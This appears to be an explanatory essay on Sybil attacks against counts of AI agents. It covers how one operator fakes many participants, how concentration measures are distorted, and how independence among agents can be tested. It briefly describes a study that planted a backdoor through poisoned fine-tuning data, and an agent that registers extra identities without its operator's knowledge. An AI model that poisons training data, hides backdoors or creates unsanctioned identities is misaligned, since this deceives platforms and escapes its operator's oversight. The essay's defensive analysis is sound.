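# Sybil attacks on counts of AI agents: why distinct identifiers mislead and how independence can be tested

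## What is counted when AI agents are counted

In a Sybil attack, one party tries to pass for many participants by using many names. The term comes from research on computer networks in the early 2000s. Such attacks matter again because of AI agents, programs in which a large language model repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools and observes the result. Agents already carry out transactions, start further agents and work across company boundaries with little human supervision. Anyone who runs a market, forum or vote that admits them will want to know how many separate participants there are.

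It is easy to count identifiers, meaning the names, keys, accounts and addresses under which agents appear to others. But people often want to know the number of operators. An operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent's goals, holds its keys and can stop it. The two counts can differ greatly. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues noted in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government.

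### Four counts of one population

People also use "an agent" to mean two things that lie between the identifier and the operator: the instance and the underlying model. An instance is a single running copy of a system with its own context (the instructions and conversation that the model processes). *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties an instance to one context window and one initial user, so a chat session is roughly one instance, and a user who asks the chatbot to regenerate a response creates another. The underlying model is the set of trained weights from which the instances run. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that two deployments of the same weights are the same model even if they behave differently, and that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes.

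It also helps to distinguish the operator from the company that serves the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which Chan and colleagues call the deployer. Two shopkeepers who rent the same model from Anthropic share a model and a deployer, but they are two operators because they give their agents different goals. Both depend on Anthropic, which could cut them off at the same time, but that is a different dependency from taking orders from the same person.

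A made-up case shows how much the four numbers can differ. A marketing firm rents access to one model, starts 40 instances, each with a different persona, and has each instance open three accounts on a forum. An unconnected person then joins with one instance of the same model and one account. Later, the firm moves half of its instances to another developer's model.

| Situation on the forum | Identifiers | Instances | Models | Operators |
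|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm alone | 120 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| The newcomer joins | 121 | 41 | 1 | 2 |
| The firm adopts a second model | 121 | 41 | 2 | 2 |

When the only independent participant joins, the number of accounts rises by less than one per cent. The number of models then doubles, although no new participant has joined. Every figure in the table is correct, but it is a mistake to read one column as if it were another.

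Counting identifiers can also underestimate the number of agents. Otsuka and colleagues report that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, the access codes for online services. A count of keys in those organisations would record all the agents that share a key as one agent.

It isn't always obvious where one agent ends and another begins. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, brings in models from other companies, and ends up on a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or eighteen, and counting models, instances or clusters of shared goals gives a different total each time. Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals where the law aims to deter the agents themselves. Where it aims to hold a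 human to account, they need only a link from each action to a person.

Large published totals are usually based on one of the four columns, with little discussion of which one. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. This is a count of instances derived from chip supply, so it would be the same whether ten companies or ten million people operated them.

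### Douceur's result

The name "Sybil attack" and the basic theory come from John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. The paper concerns peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers share work without a central server. Users of these networks can protect a file from loss by storing copies on several machines, and keep it private by splitting it so that no machine holds the whole. Both protections fail if the machines are really one machine under several names.

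Douceur distinguishes an entity, the actual party at the far end, from an identity, which is all that a remote stranger can observe. A code computed from a cryptographic key makes a good identity because nobody else can forge it and it persists from one message to the next. However, the key's owner can generate another key. A digital signature can therefore show that two messages came from the same sender, but not that two senders are different parties. Douceur observed that most earlier research had concentrated on persistence and unforgeability rather than distinctness.

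If no authority vouches for identities, a participant can either test newcomers directly or accept those vouched for by participants it has already accepted. A direct test must set each newcomer a task that one machine could not complete twice in the time allowed, such as solving a computational puzzle. Since the weakest legitimate participant must be able to pass, an attacker with 1,000 times that participant's resources can pass as 1,000 participants. If the tests do not all happen at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same machine to pass one test after another under new names, without limit.

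Vouching makes the problem worse. If a network accepts any identity that has ten vouchers, an attacker who gets ten false identities accepted can then admit as many more as it likes. If the honest participants test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with the weakest machine can get many false identities accepted. Among 1,000 honest participants, it can approach 100 separate groups of ten, using a different name with each, and collect enough vouchers for every name. A network that can tolerate a third of its identities being false would then tolerate only a third of one per cent of its entities being dishonest.

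All this can be ruled out only if every participant has nearly identical resources, all participants test all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty parties in the whole system. Douceur judged that these conditions could be neither justified as assumptions nor achieved in a large network.

The argument applies to any kind of party, because an entity in the proofs simply has some resources, sends messages, and either follows the rules or does not. It could be a laptop, a company or a language model with a budget. The proofs also assume that every message arrives and that nobody can flood the network. Both assumptions favor the defenders, so a more realistic setting would only weaken their position.

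The result leaves a fairly broad exception for systems with an authority that ties identities to entities. That authority can be explicit, like a certification agency, or it can go unnoticed. One storage network of the time named each machine partly by its internet address, and so relied on the bodies that allocate addresses. Douceur warned that a proposed change to the address system would undo much of that protection. The result also concerns what an attacker *can* do and doesn't estimate how often anyone tries. Even where resource tests cannot prevent extra identities, they still make each one take resources to create.

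### What changes with AI agents

Douceur's paper opens with a remark by Judith Donath, who reported a claim that people can keep inventing online personas as long as they have the time and energy. Time and energy do limit people, so faking product reviews at scale has required hired teams. They limit an operator of agents much less. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which deals with trust between agents and blockchains, duplicating an agent's capabilities has almost no marginal cost, and the checks that limit each human to one account do not work on agents, because an agent has no body for a biometric test to examine.

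Giving each newcomer little weight does not stop an attacker who can create many identities. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a reputation protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain, and includes a proof that an attacker with *m* false identities gains extra influence of at most the order of *m* × *w*, where *w* is the minimum weight of any identity. This bound offers little protection if *m* can easily be made large. If, for illustration, a newcomer has a hundredth of an established reviewer's weight, a thousand newcomers match ten such reviewers, and a script can start a thousand agents. *Deliberative Curation* acknowledges this and proposes adding limits on the rate of identity creation, registration costs for each operator and detection of suspicious behaviour.

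Copies of an agent can also look different from one another. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input. An operator can widen these differences on purpose by giving each copy separate instructions, memories and tools. An operator who gives forty instances different biographies can fake agreement among what look like forty different characters. Visible differences between agents are therefore weak evidence that they have separate operators.

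The threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a "Sybil swarm" of identities that are distinct and individually valid. The attacker does not have to forge anything, so an inspector who checks the credentials one at a time will find nothing wrong with them.

Good identity practice increases the number of identifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent ID as, at minimum, a unique identifier for one instance. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) assigns a new ID to every execution of a short-lived agent, every copy and every sub-agent, even one that runs for a few seconds. Investigators need these separate IDs to know which run did the damage. But a careful operator under such a scheme will have far more identifiers than a careless one who puts everything on a single key. The scheme also requires a verifiable link from each sub-agent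 to its parent, which someone counting participants could use if they can see it.

Many operators openly run large numbers of agents. ITmedia's Japanese news report *社内9部門、62体のエージェントをどう運用？* describes the 62 agents at Uravation, a training and consulting firm that published an organisation chart of them in September 2026. Nine are managers and 53 work in nine departments. One sorts the mail, another checks 18 web pages each morning, and another checks that the automatic monitoring jobs are running. The firm built all of them with one product, Anthropic's Claude Code. ITPro's *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* reports that Bill McDermott, chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, expects the average Fortune 500 company to have 2.5 agents per employee within two years. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in the forecast.

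So running many agents is not in itself a sign of bad faith, and definitions of a Sybil that leave out intent need careful handling. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025), a mathematical paper on markets, assigns each identity to one principal, the real economic actor behind it, and labels an identity a Sybil if its principal controls at least one other. If Uravation's 62 agents joined a market with 38 agents that each had a separate operator, the market would have 100 identities, 39 principals and a Sybil share of 62%, even though nobody had deceived anyone. The definition is suitable for proving what a mechanism can withstand, but not for accusing an operator of deception. Uravation would be carrying out a Sybil attack if it entered its agents somewhere as 62 participants in order to gain the weight of 62.

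The count can be wrong even when operators are honest. Bara (2026) shows in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* how a system that sends one document to several agents and then pools their reports can unintentionally count the document several times. Reid and colleagues also consider an agent that registers extra identities because a better reputation helps it with its task. Its operator may not know about these identities, but they all still belong to one operator.

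### What rests on the count

Reid and colleagues warn that an attacker with many identities can saturate any process that uses the number of agents as a signal. There are at least five common ones:

- Votes. Where every identifier has a ballot, an operator with enough identifiers decides the outcome alone. No current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct, according to *Toward Web 4.0*.
- Reputation scores. A false count lets an operator write its own references, as when identities A, B and C all report good dealings with D and the same attacker owns all four. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated a clique of five to ten agents that mostly called one another. Of the four ranking methods under comparison, the one that looked only at usage gave the clique the most weight, although its members were slightly slower and riskier than average.
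- Corroboration of a claim. Repetition of one source passes for independent confirmation, and confidence rises with no new evidence behind it. In Bara's example, three analysts predict that a firm will default. If one has read the accounts, another has seen bank payment data and another has interviewed suppliers, their agreement means a good deal more than if all three have read the same credit-rating report.
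- Claims that a market or network is decentralised. Control appears to lie in thousands of hands when one operator has most of it. Reid and colleagues describe a single party that fabricates many independent decision-makers in order to evade the enforcement of competition rules.
- Claims that no single system dominates. Each identifier's share of activity can be tiny while one operator, or one model, accounts for most of the total. Here even a perfect count of operators may not help, because a thousand honest and unconnected operators can all run the same model, and in open environments, as Reid and colleagues point out, no deploying organisation can observe how far that is so.

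## How splitting one operator into many identifiers changes each measure

Measures of how plural a population of agents is usually start from a list of shares, where each share is one identifier's fraction of the total votes, activity, wealth or capability. The shares add up to 1. Economists, ecologists and blockchain researchers have devised many formulas that turn such a list into a single number. If an operator spreads its share over more identifiers, nearly all of these numbers change, even though the operators are the same. The size of the change, and sometimes its direction, depends on the formula.

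### The measures

In the formulas below, *s* is a participant's share, *n* is the number of participants and Σ means "add up over all participants".

- Headcount. The number of participants with any share at all.
- Largest share. The share of the biggest participant. Adding up the shares of the three or four biggest gives what economists call a concentration ratio.
- Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The sum of the squared shares, Σ*s*². It is 1 if one participant holds everything and 1/*n* if all *n* participants are equal. Competition authorities square percentages instead of fractions, so their version goes up to 10,000.
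- Effective number. One divided by the HHI.
- Entropy-based effective number. The exponential of Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ*s* ln *s*). Entropy measures how hard it is to guess who holds a randomly chosen unit of whatever the participants share.
- Nakamoto coefficient. The smallest number of participants who together hold more than half. It matters for blockchains because a majority can often override everyone else.
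- Gini coefficient. The average gap between two participants, divided by twice the average holding: ΣΣ|*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n*²*μ*), where the *x*'s are the holdings and *μ* is their mean. It is 0 if all holdings are equal and approaches 1 if one participant among very many holds everything.

An effective number is the number of equal participants that would give the same value of a measure as the actual population. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) describes these equal participants as an imaginary population with perfect balance. An effective number of 2.5 means that the actual population is as concentrated as 2.5 equal participants would be.

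Four of these measures are closely related through Hill numbers, a family of formulas that ecologists use to count species. The formula is (Σ*s*^*q*)^(1/(1−*q*)), where the order *q* controls how much small participants matter. Order 0 gives the headcount, and order 2 gives one divided by the HHI. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is the entropy-based number. As *q* approaches infinity, the result approaches one divided by the largest share. Hill numbers treat any two participants as completely different, a limitation that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) addresses with versions that account for similarity.

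### One operator becomes sixty identifiers

Suppose one operator accounts for 60% of the activity in a market for agents and four others account for 10% each. The HHI is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40, and the effective number is 2.5. The first operator then splits its activity evenly across 60 identifiers, each with 1% of the market's activity. The HHI falls to 60 × 0.01² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.046, and the effective number rises to 21.7. The table also shows a smaller and a larger split of the same 60%.

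| Measure | One identifier | 6 of 10% | 60 of 1% | 600 of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 5 | 10 | 64 | 604 |
| Largest share | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| HHI | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| Effective number | 2.5 | 10 | 21.7 | 24.6 |
| Entropy-based number | 3.4 | 10 | 39.8 | 158 |
| Nakamoto coefficient | 1 | 6 | 15 | 105 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

There are five operators in every column. Once the first operator has 60 identifiers, the largest identifiers in the market belong to the four small operators, so an investigator looking for a dominant participant would start with them instead of the first operator.

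On the scale that competition authorities use, the HHI falls from 4,000 to 460, a change large enough that it could affect a legal judgement. *SoK* (Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on measuring blockchain decentralisation, quotes US guidelines that call a market highly concentrated above 2,500 and unconcentrated below 1,500. The US authorities lowered these thresholds in 2023, but 460 is still in the unconcentrated range.

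The two effective numbers agree when there are ten equal identifiers, then diverge as the first operator splits further. The HHI-based number levels off just below 25. The first operator's contribution to the HHI shrinks toward zero, but the four small operators always contribute 0.04, which caps the effective number at 1/0.04 = 25. The entropy-based number has no ceiling and keeps growing as long as the operator keeps splitting.

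This is a reason to prefer the HHI-based number where splitting is likely. But the ceiling on that number depends on the other participants' shares, so it gives the least protection where one operator is most dominant. If the first operator had 98% and two others had 1% each, the first could raise the effective number to nearly 5,000 by splitting.

### An upper bound on the number of operators

The HHI fell with every split in the table, and no split can raise it. Suppose an operator divides its share into two parts, *a* and *b*. Its contribution to the HHI changes from (*a* + *b*)², which equals *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*, to *a*² + *b*². The index therefore falls by 2*ab*, which cannot be negative. Creating more than two identifiers means dividing one of the parts again, and the same argument applies to each division.

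A series of such splits would turn the true list of operators into the visible list of identifiers. The HHI over identifiers is therefore never higher than the HHI over operators, and the effective number over identifiers is an upper bound on the effective number over operators.

The same is true of the other Hill numbers. This follows from the chain rule in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), which gives the diversity of a divided population from the diversity of the undivided population and of its parts. The rule is simplest for entropy. The entropy over identifiers is the entropy over operators plus the average entropy within each operator, weighted by the operators' shares. In the example, the split adds 0.6 × ln 60 to the entropy. This multiplies the entropy-based number by 60^0.6, or about 11.7, raising it from 3.4 to 39.8.

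An upper bound is useful if it is low. If 10,000 agents have an effective number of 3, their operators have an effective number of at most 3, however many of the agents secretly share an operator. If the agents' effective number is 21.7, there could be 64 separate operators or just one. Discovering hidden common control could therefore overturn a finding that a population is plural, but not a finding that it is concentrated.

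The proof holds only if each identifier belongs to a single operator. Operators sometimes share one, as when a company's agents use one API key on behalf of different clients, or when a cryptocurrency exchange keeps its customers' tokens at one address. If the 60% in the example were an exchange address holding equal amounts for 60 unconnected customers, the effective number would be 2.5 over identifiers but 21.7 over owners. In a population with both splitting and pooling, the figure over identifiers could be too high or too low.

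Whether an analyst should count an exchange's address as one entity or count the customers behind it depends on what the analyst wants to know. Ovezik and colleagues treat an exchange as one entity, which makes sense for studying who can move the tokens. An analyst studying who profits from them would want to count the customers.

Blockchain data can show the size of this effect because the ledgers are public and researchers can sometimes work out which addresses belong to the same operator. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (Liu, Ji and Lin, 2026) examines 885,011 addresses that held a positive balance of LINK, the Chainlink network's token. The HHI was 135 out of 10,000 when the researchers counted each address separately, and 562 after they merged the addresses they could attribute to the same operator. The effective number fell from about 74 to about 18, and the true figure may be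 lower still because the attribution was incomplete.

Of the 20 measurement studies in the survey by Ovezik and colleagues, 13 did not group addresses or blocks by owner at all. Ovezik and colleagues conclude that these 13 studies probably overestimated decentralisation.

Besides splitting, the choice of which addresses to count can also distort these measures. Liu and colleagues also measured UNI, the voting token of the Uniswap exchange, and at first found it about six times as concentrated as LINK, with an HHI of 872. Most of the gap came from tokens held by the issuers or sent to addresses from which nobody can retrieve them. Without those addresses, the HHI was 109 for UNI and 115 for LINK. Across all the defensible choices they tried, UNI's HHI ranged from 109 to 2,336. They recommend that researchers publish a range along with the choices behind it.

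### The Gini coefficient can move either way

Splitting can raise the Gini coefficient while lowering the HHI, although people use both to argue that a system is or isn't centralised. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two actors who hold 10 each. The second moves 1 to a new account, so the visible holdings become 10, 9 and 1. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.30, while the HHI falls from 0.50 to 0.455. An outsider using the Gini coefficient would conclude that the population had become less equal.

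The Gini coefficient rises because it compares every participant with every other, and the split has added a poor participant. The HHI adds up the participants' contributions, and a poor participant contributes very little.

In the table above, as the operator makes more identifiers, the coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0 when there are ten equal identifiers, then climbs back towards 0.40. A reading of about 0.40 could therefore come from one dominant operator using a single identifier or from the same operator using thousands.

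An operator can change the Gini coefficient just by opening empty accounts, without moving anything into them. Ovezik and colleagues note that holdings of 3, 2 and 1 have a Gini coefficient of 0.22, and that adding a participant with nothing raises it to 0.42. If the operators in the example opened 60 empty accounts, the coefficient would rise from 0.40 to 0.95, while the HHI would stay the same. Someone could therefore make a rival's platform look unequal by repeatedly registering there and leaving, provided that the analyst counted inactive accounts.

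Splitting can raise one standard version of the Gini coefficient while lowering another. Ray (2021), in *Notes on “Notes on the Gini Coefficient(s)”*, compares the version above with one that divides by *n*(*n* − 1) instead of *n*². The two rank distributions in the same order if the population size is fixed, but they can disagree if it varies, as it does when an operator splits. Suppose two operators hold 70% and 30%, and the first divides its share into 53% and 17%. The version above rises from 0.20 to 0.24, while the other falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

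A more basic objection to using the Gini coefficient here is that it measures inequality, which *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) argues is not the same as centralisation. If one party holds everything and is the only one on the list, the coefficient is 0 because there is nobody to be unequal to. It is also 0 for a thousand participants with equal shares.

The Gini coefficient can also stay the same. When Liu and colleagues merged the LINK addresses, the HHI quadrupled, but the Gini coefficient, already 0.990, was unchanged to four decimal places. So many addresses hold next to nothing that combining some large holders barely changes the average gap between holdings. A study that reports only the Gini coefficient could miss that many of the largest accounts have the same owner.

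### Why no formula over shares can resist splitting

All the usual measures change when one operator splits into several identifiers. Yaish and colleagues proved that any measure unaffected by splitting would lack almost all the properties people want. They write about wealth, but the argument applies to anything an actor can divide among several names without changing the total.

Their model has a hidden list of what each real actor owns and a visible list of what each identity holds. A measure of inequality is a continuous function that turns a list of any length into one number. The established literature asks it to have four properties:

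- Symmetry. Reordering the list does not change the result.
- Scale independence. Multiplying every holding by the same factor does not change the result, so it makes no difference whether the list is in dollars or cents.
- Population insensitivity. Duplicating the whole population does not change the result, so that (5, 10) and (5, 10, 5, 10) are equally unequal.
- The transfer principle. Moving some wealth from a richer participant to a poorer one must lower the result, provided that the giver does not end up poorer than the receiver.

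A further property, Sybil-proofness, requires a measure to give the same result for the hidden list and for every visible list that the actors could produce from it by splitting their wealth.

Their Theorem 1 is that no Sybil-proof measure satisfies the transfer principle. If two real actors hold 0.9 and 0.1, and the richer one gives the other 0.4, each has 0.5, and by the transfer principle the measure must fall. But a single actor who owns everything can appear as either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.5, 0.5), and a Sybil-proof measure must give both lists the value it gives to one owner of everything. The two lists would then need to have both the same value and different values, which is impossible.

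Replacing the transfer principle with a weaker requirement does not help. Splitting can change a measure even if the only requirement is that it be zero for perfectly equal lists and above zero for all others. If one actor holds 5 and another holds 10, the second can split its holdings equally between two identifiers. The unequal list (5, 10) then becomes the equal list (5, 5, 5), and the measure falls to zero.

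They then work out which measures are Sybil-proof, and the same imaginary single owner does most of the work. Any list could be the result of one actor's splitting, so a Sybil-proof measure must give the list the same value as a single holding of the same total. The result can depend on the total and nothing else. (The formal definition in the paper also requires different totals to give different results. That is slightly too strong, since a measure that always returns zero is Sybil-proof too.)

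If the measure has one more of the usual properties, it can't depend even on the total, so it gives every list the same value. This holds for scale independence because rescaling can turn any total into any other without changing the result. Yaish and colleagues also prove it for population insensitivity. A single holding of 100 must have the same value as (50, 50), because its owner could split it. But (50, 50) is a duplicated population of one participant with 50, so it must have the same value as 50 alone. Repeating the argument gives 25, then 12.5, and so on towards zero. Since the measure is continuous, every list must have the value that it assigns to an owner of nothing.

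Shares always add up to 1, so their total is the same for every population. Any Sybil-proof measure over a list of shares must therefore return the same number for every population, which makes it useless.

No function of the shares alone can reliably recover the number of operators, because different numbers of operators can produce the same list of shares. The list with 60 entries of 1% and four of 10% might come from 64 operators, five or one, but a function would return the same answer in all three cases. This limit applies equally to raising the shares to a different power, averaging the HHI with the Gini coefficient, and training a model to predict the number of operators from the shares.

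Ignoring small identifiers fails for the same reason. About half of the studies that Ovezik and colleagues reviewed used a cutoff, such as counting only the richest 1,000 addresses. An operator that knows the cutoff can keep each identifier just above it, while the analyst excludes genuine small participants. The choice of cutoff can also reverse the measured trend. For Bitcoin, the Gini coefficient of the top 1,000 addresses and that of all addresses had a correlation over time of −0.93, so when one rose the other usually fell.

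The theorem does not rule out methods that use outside information about who operates the identifiers, such as payment records, shared servers or a registry. An analyst who learns that 60 identifiers have the same operator can add up their shares and recover the HHI of 0.40.

Sybil-proofness is also a very demanding standard, because it requires exactly the same result after any split, even if a single actor might own everything. The HHI is nowhere near Sybil-proof, but the upper bound it gives is still informative in some cases. Yaish and colleagues suggest that future work might consider a limited number of Sybils or approximate guarantees.

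The HHI already allows a simple guarantee of this kind. If no operator has more than *k* identifiers, the square of an operator's share is at most *k* times the sum of the squares of its identifiers' shares, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The effective number of operators is therefore at least the effective number of identifiers divided by *k*. If the limit is three identifiers per operator and the effective number of identifiers is 21.7, the effective number of operators is between 7.2 and 21.7. If the limit is 60, the lower bound is below 1 and adds no information, because the effective number is always at least 1.

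The value of *k* is hard to justify. A platform that can enforce a limit of three identifiers per operator must already be able to recognise an operator that comes back for a fourth. Yaish and colleagues also warn that the quantities such guarantees depend on have proved hard to estimate in practice.

### When new identifiers bring new weight

So far the operator has only divided what it already had. Yaish and colleagues' model includes this limit by requiring the visible wealth to add up to the hidden wealth. This condition is reasonable for tokens, money or computing power, since opening a second account doesn't double anyone's balance. Votes, posts and endorsements are different because a new identifier often adds more of them.

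Creating votes is a more serious attack than splitting wealth because it takes influence away from everyone else. Splitting wealth leaves the other participants with what they had and only makes the measurement wrong. If 10 honest agents have one vote each and an attacker adds 90 fabricated agents, the honest agents' share of the votes falls from 100% to 10%. The attacker needs only 11 fabricated agents for a majority and can reach 99% with 990.

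The measures over identifiers improve or stay the same during this attack. Headcount and the effective number both rise from 10 to 100, the largest share falls from 10% to 1%, and the Gini coefficient stays at 0. But the effective number over operators drops from 10 to 1.2, because one operator now has 90% of the votes. The upper bound still holds, since 100 is more than 1.2, but it can rise even while the quantity it bounds falls sharply.

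Fabricated votes also remove the ceiling on the effective number over identifiers. In the earlier example, it could not exceed 25 because the four small operators kept their 10% each. Fabricated votes shrink every honest share, so an attacker can raise the effective number without limit.

Weight that an operator can create, such as reviews, can also make a population look *more* concentrated. Suppose ten sellers have ten reviews each, so the effective number of sellers, based on their shares of reviews, is 10. If an operator uses fake accounts to post 100 reviews of one rival, that rival has 55% of the reviews and the effective number drops to 3.1. All ten sellers are real and separate, but the false identities are among the reviewers, whom an analyst counting sellers might not think to check.

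Some systems let an operator gain influence by splitting a fixed resource among many identifiers. Under quadratic voting, a person who wants *v* votes on a question must spend *v*² credits, so people can express stronger preferences, but each additional vote takes more credits than the last. One participant with 100 credits can get 10 votes. If the same participant divides the credits among 100 identifiers, each can get one vote, for a total of 100, or ten times as many votes from the same credits. Owocki (2026), in *Identity Infrastructure*, argues that quadratic voting, quadratic funding and other schemes that depend on counting people degrade without a way to tell unique humans from manufactured identities. He was writing for Gitcoin, which funds projects through such schemes and so has an interest in the subject.

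An operator can increase even its wealth by opening many accounts if a platform hands out wealth per account. Blockchain projects often give users free tokens to attract more users, and Yaish and colleagues describe "airdrop farmers", who open many accounts to collect the gift repeatedly. Some of these tokens carry voting rights, so a farmer can turn false identities into real holdings and then into votes. The farmer keeps those votes even if the platform later switches from one vote per account to one vote per token.

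The kind of weight also determines what an analyst should do after finding that several identifiers share an operator. If the weights are tokens that the operator bought, adding up the balances gives the right answer. Adding up the 90 fabricated votes gives the attacker 90% of the total, which correctly describes who would win a vote held today. But if the rule was supposed to be one vote per operator, the attacker was entitled to only one vote out of 11. The analyst then has to merge the identifiers and cancel the other 89 votes, which makes the effective number 11 instead of 1.2.

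## Deciding what independence has to mean for the purpose

Merging identifiers by operator gives the right count for a vote, but agents with different operators can still depend on one another. They may read the same documents, run on the same servers or descend from the same model. Almost any two agents share something, so an analyst who demanded complete independence would have to treat nearly the whole population as one participant. It is more useful to start from the harm the analyst wants to avoid and ask which kind of dependence would cause it.

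### Which dependence does harm

Suppose the two shopkeepers in the earlier example, whose agents run on the same model, have never met, but their agents also share a cloud provider. If a trade association polls its members' agents, these two should get two votes, because neither shopkeeper can tell the other's agent how to vote. But if the association wants one agent to take over when the other fails, these two are a poor choice, because an outage at the cloud provider would stop both.

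A bank that runs two agents can have the opposite problem. Suppose the agents use models from different developers and run on different clouds, but both work from the same credit file.

| Purpose | Dependence that does harm | The shopkeepers' agents | The bank's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Common control | Separate | Not separate |
| Corroboration | Common sources or errors | Separate sources, similar errors | Not separate |
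| Resilience to an outage | Common hosting | Not separate | Separate |
| Resistance to a shared flaw | Common training lineage | Not separate | Separate |

Agents are under common control when they answer to the same operator, openly or not. *Toward Web 4.0* calls for a notion of uniqueness that suits agents, and suggests it could be based on model fingerprints, operator attestations or staked collateral. Of these, only the attestations identify operators. If each fingerprint had one vote, the shopkeepers would share one vote and the bank would have two. Collateral makes extra votes more expensive, but a rich operator can still buy them.

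When agents are used to corroborate an answer, the harm comes from counting one piece of evidence, or one mistake, several times. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a formula for the probability that a unanimous answer to a yes-or-no question is right. If *K* advisers are independent and each is right with probability *p*, that probability is 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*K*). For five advisers who are each right 70% of the time, it is 98.6%. If four of them simply copied the fifth, it is only 70%, but the user sees the same five votes.

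Bara notes that a system can produce such copies itself by passing one agent's output to another as input. Separate sources do not help much if the agents misread them in the same way. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Agreement alone does not show dependence, because two competent forecasters will often agree by both being right. Under the classical condition, forecasters are independent if, once the truth is fixed, one's answer does not help to predict another's. A shared document breaks this condition, since it can lead everyone who reads it to the same error. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proposes holding fixed both the truth and every common cause of the judgements, including shared evidence and discussion,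 which makes independence plausible again. The guarantee for large groups is then weaker. As a group grows, it becomes more accurate on questions where its members tend to be competent, but it remains fallible at any size unless they are always competent.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence between opinions. Which one applies depends on the causal network in which people interact and form their opinions. So a claim that ten agents independently confirmed something is incomplete unless it specifies the causes they might share.

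The kind of independence needed for resilience depends on what might fail. In their study of blockchains, Ovezik and colleagues look at who makes the machines as well as who hosts them, because a defective part or a hardware bug can affect every machine from one vendor. They also consider geography, by region for physical safety and by jurisdiction for legal compliance. If two agents run in different cities in the same country, a flood in one city could leave the other agent running, but a national ban could stop both.

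It also matters whether the failure is an accident or an attack. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's essay *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, republished by FEE, separates fault tolerance from attack resistance. The bank's two agents would tolerate a fault at one cloud provider, but an attacker who got into the bank's administrator account could stop both. Common control therefore matters for resilience if the threat is an attack on the owner.

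A shared flaw is a problem of training lineage, the chain of base models, data and later training from which an agent's model descends. Reid and colleagues describe work by Boisvert and colleagues, who poisoned a small fraction of the fine-tuning examples (those used to further train an existing model) and so planted a backdoor that survived later training and leaked confidential information with a success rate above 80%. Such a backdoor reaches every organisation that builds an agent on the contaminated model, even if the organisations have no connection to each other.

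### The Multilarity draft

*The Multilarity* (Reilly, 2026) is probably the most explicit attempt so far to define independence between AI participants. It is of interest for its detail rather than its authority. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, which will expire on 31 January 2027. Lawrence Reilly is its only author and lists no affiliation except "Independent". Apart from two IETF documents on the wording of requirements, the draft cites only Reilly's other drafts.

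Reilly's title plays on "singularity", the idea that one self-improving AI system might outgrow all others. In a multilarity, AI capability would grow just as dramatically but remain spread among many participants. He offers this as a design target, not a forecast, and worries that a population could look plural but be a "concealed singleton".

His unit of counting is the locus, a site at which capability is exercised and retained. Two deployments that share their weights, training corpus, control plane (the system that manages them) and operator are one locus. Two participants are distinct loci only if they differ in at least a stated majority of seven dimensions:

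- model lineage
- training corpus
- reinforcement history, the record of training by reward and feedback
- control authority
- key custody, or who holds the cryptographic keys
- operational jurisdiction
- physical substrate, such as the hardware.

A different hostname, brand, system prompt or programming interface does not make a second locus.

Reilly then defines four indicators, each for a stated scope, such as one market:

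- Capability Concentration Ratio (CCR). The share of the most advanced capability that belongs to the largest locus. Since nobody has an agreed measure of capability, Reilly requires at least two independent proxies, such as evaluation scores and share of agent actions.
- Lineage Diversity (LD). The effective number from the previous section, calculated over lineages. Dozens of vendors whose models descend from two pretraining runs would have an LD of about 2.
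- Divergence Half-Life (DHL). The time in which the behavioural distance between two loci falls by half. If two agents disagreed on 40% of test questions in January and on 20% in July, the half-life would be about six months. Reilly attributes such convergence to shared benchmarks, data and human feedback, and to models training on one another's outputs.
- Absorption Resistance (AR). The fraction of participants that nobody else can take over unilaterally and that can leave any arrangement and keep operating. Reviewers measure it by attempting takeovers in a controlled setting.

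The Multilarity Index (MI) combines the four indicators into one number between 0 and 1:

MI = *w*₁(1 − CCR) + *w*₂ norm(LD) + *w*₃ norm(DHL) + *w*₄ AR

The *w*'s are weights that the publisher chooses and must disclose.

The evidence goes into a Multilarity Attestation Record. Each record has one identifier for the participant and another for its locus, so an inspector can see when several participants share a locus. The record also includes the declared lineage, evidence for each condition the participant claims to meet, an independently verifiable timestamp, the name of the party vouching for the claims, and an expiry date.

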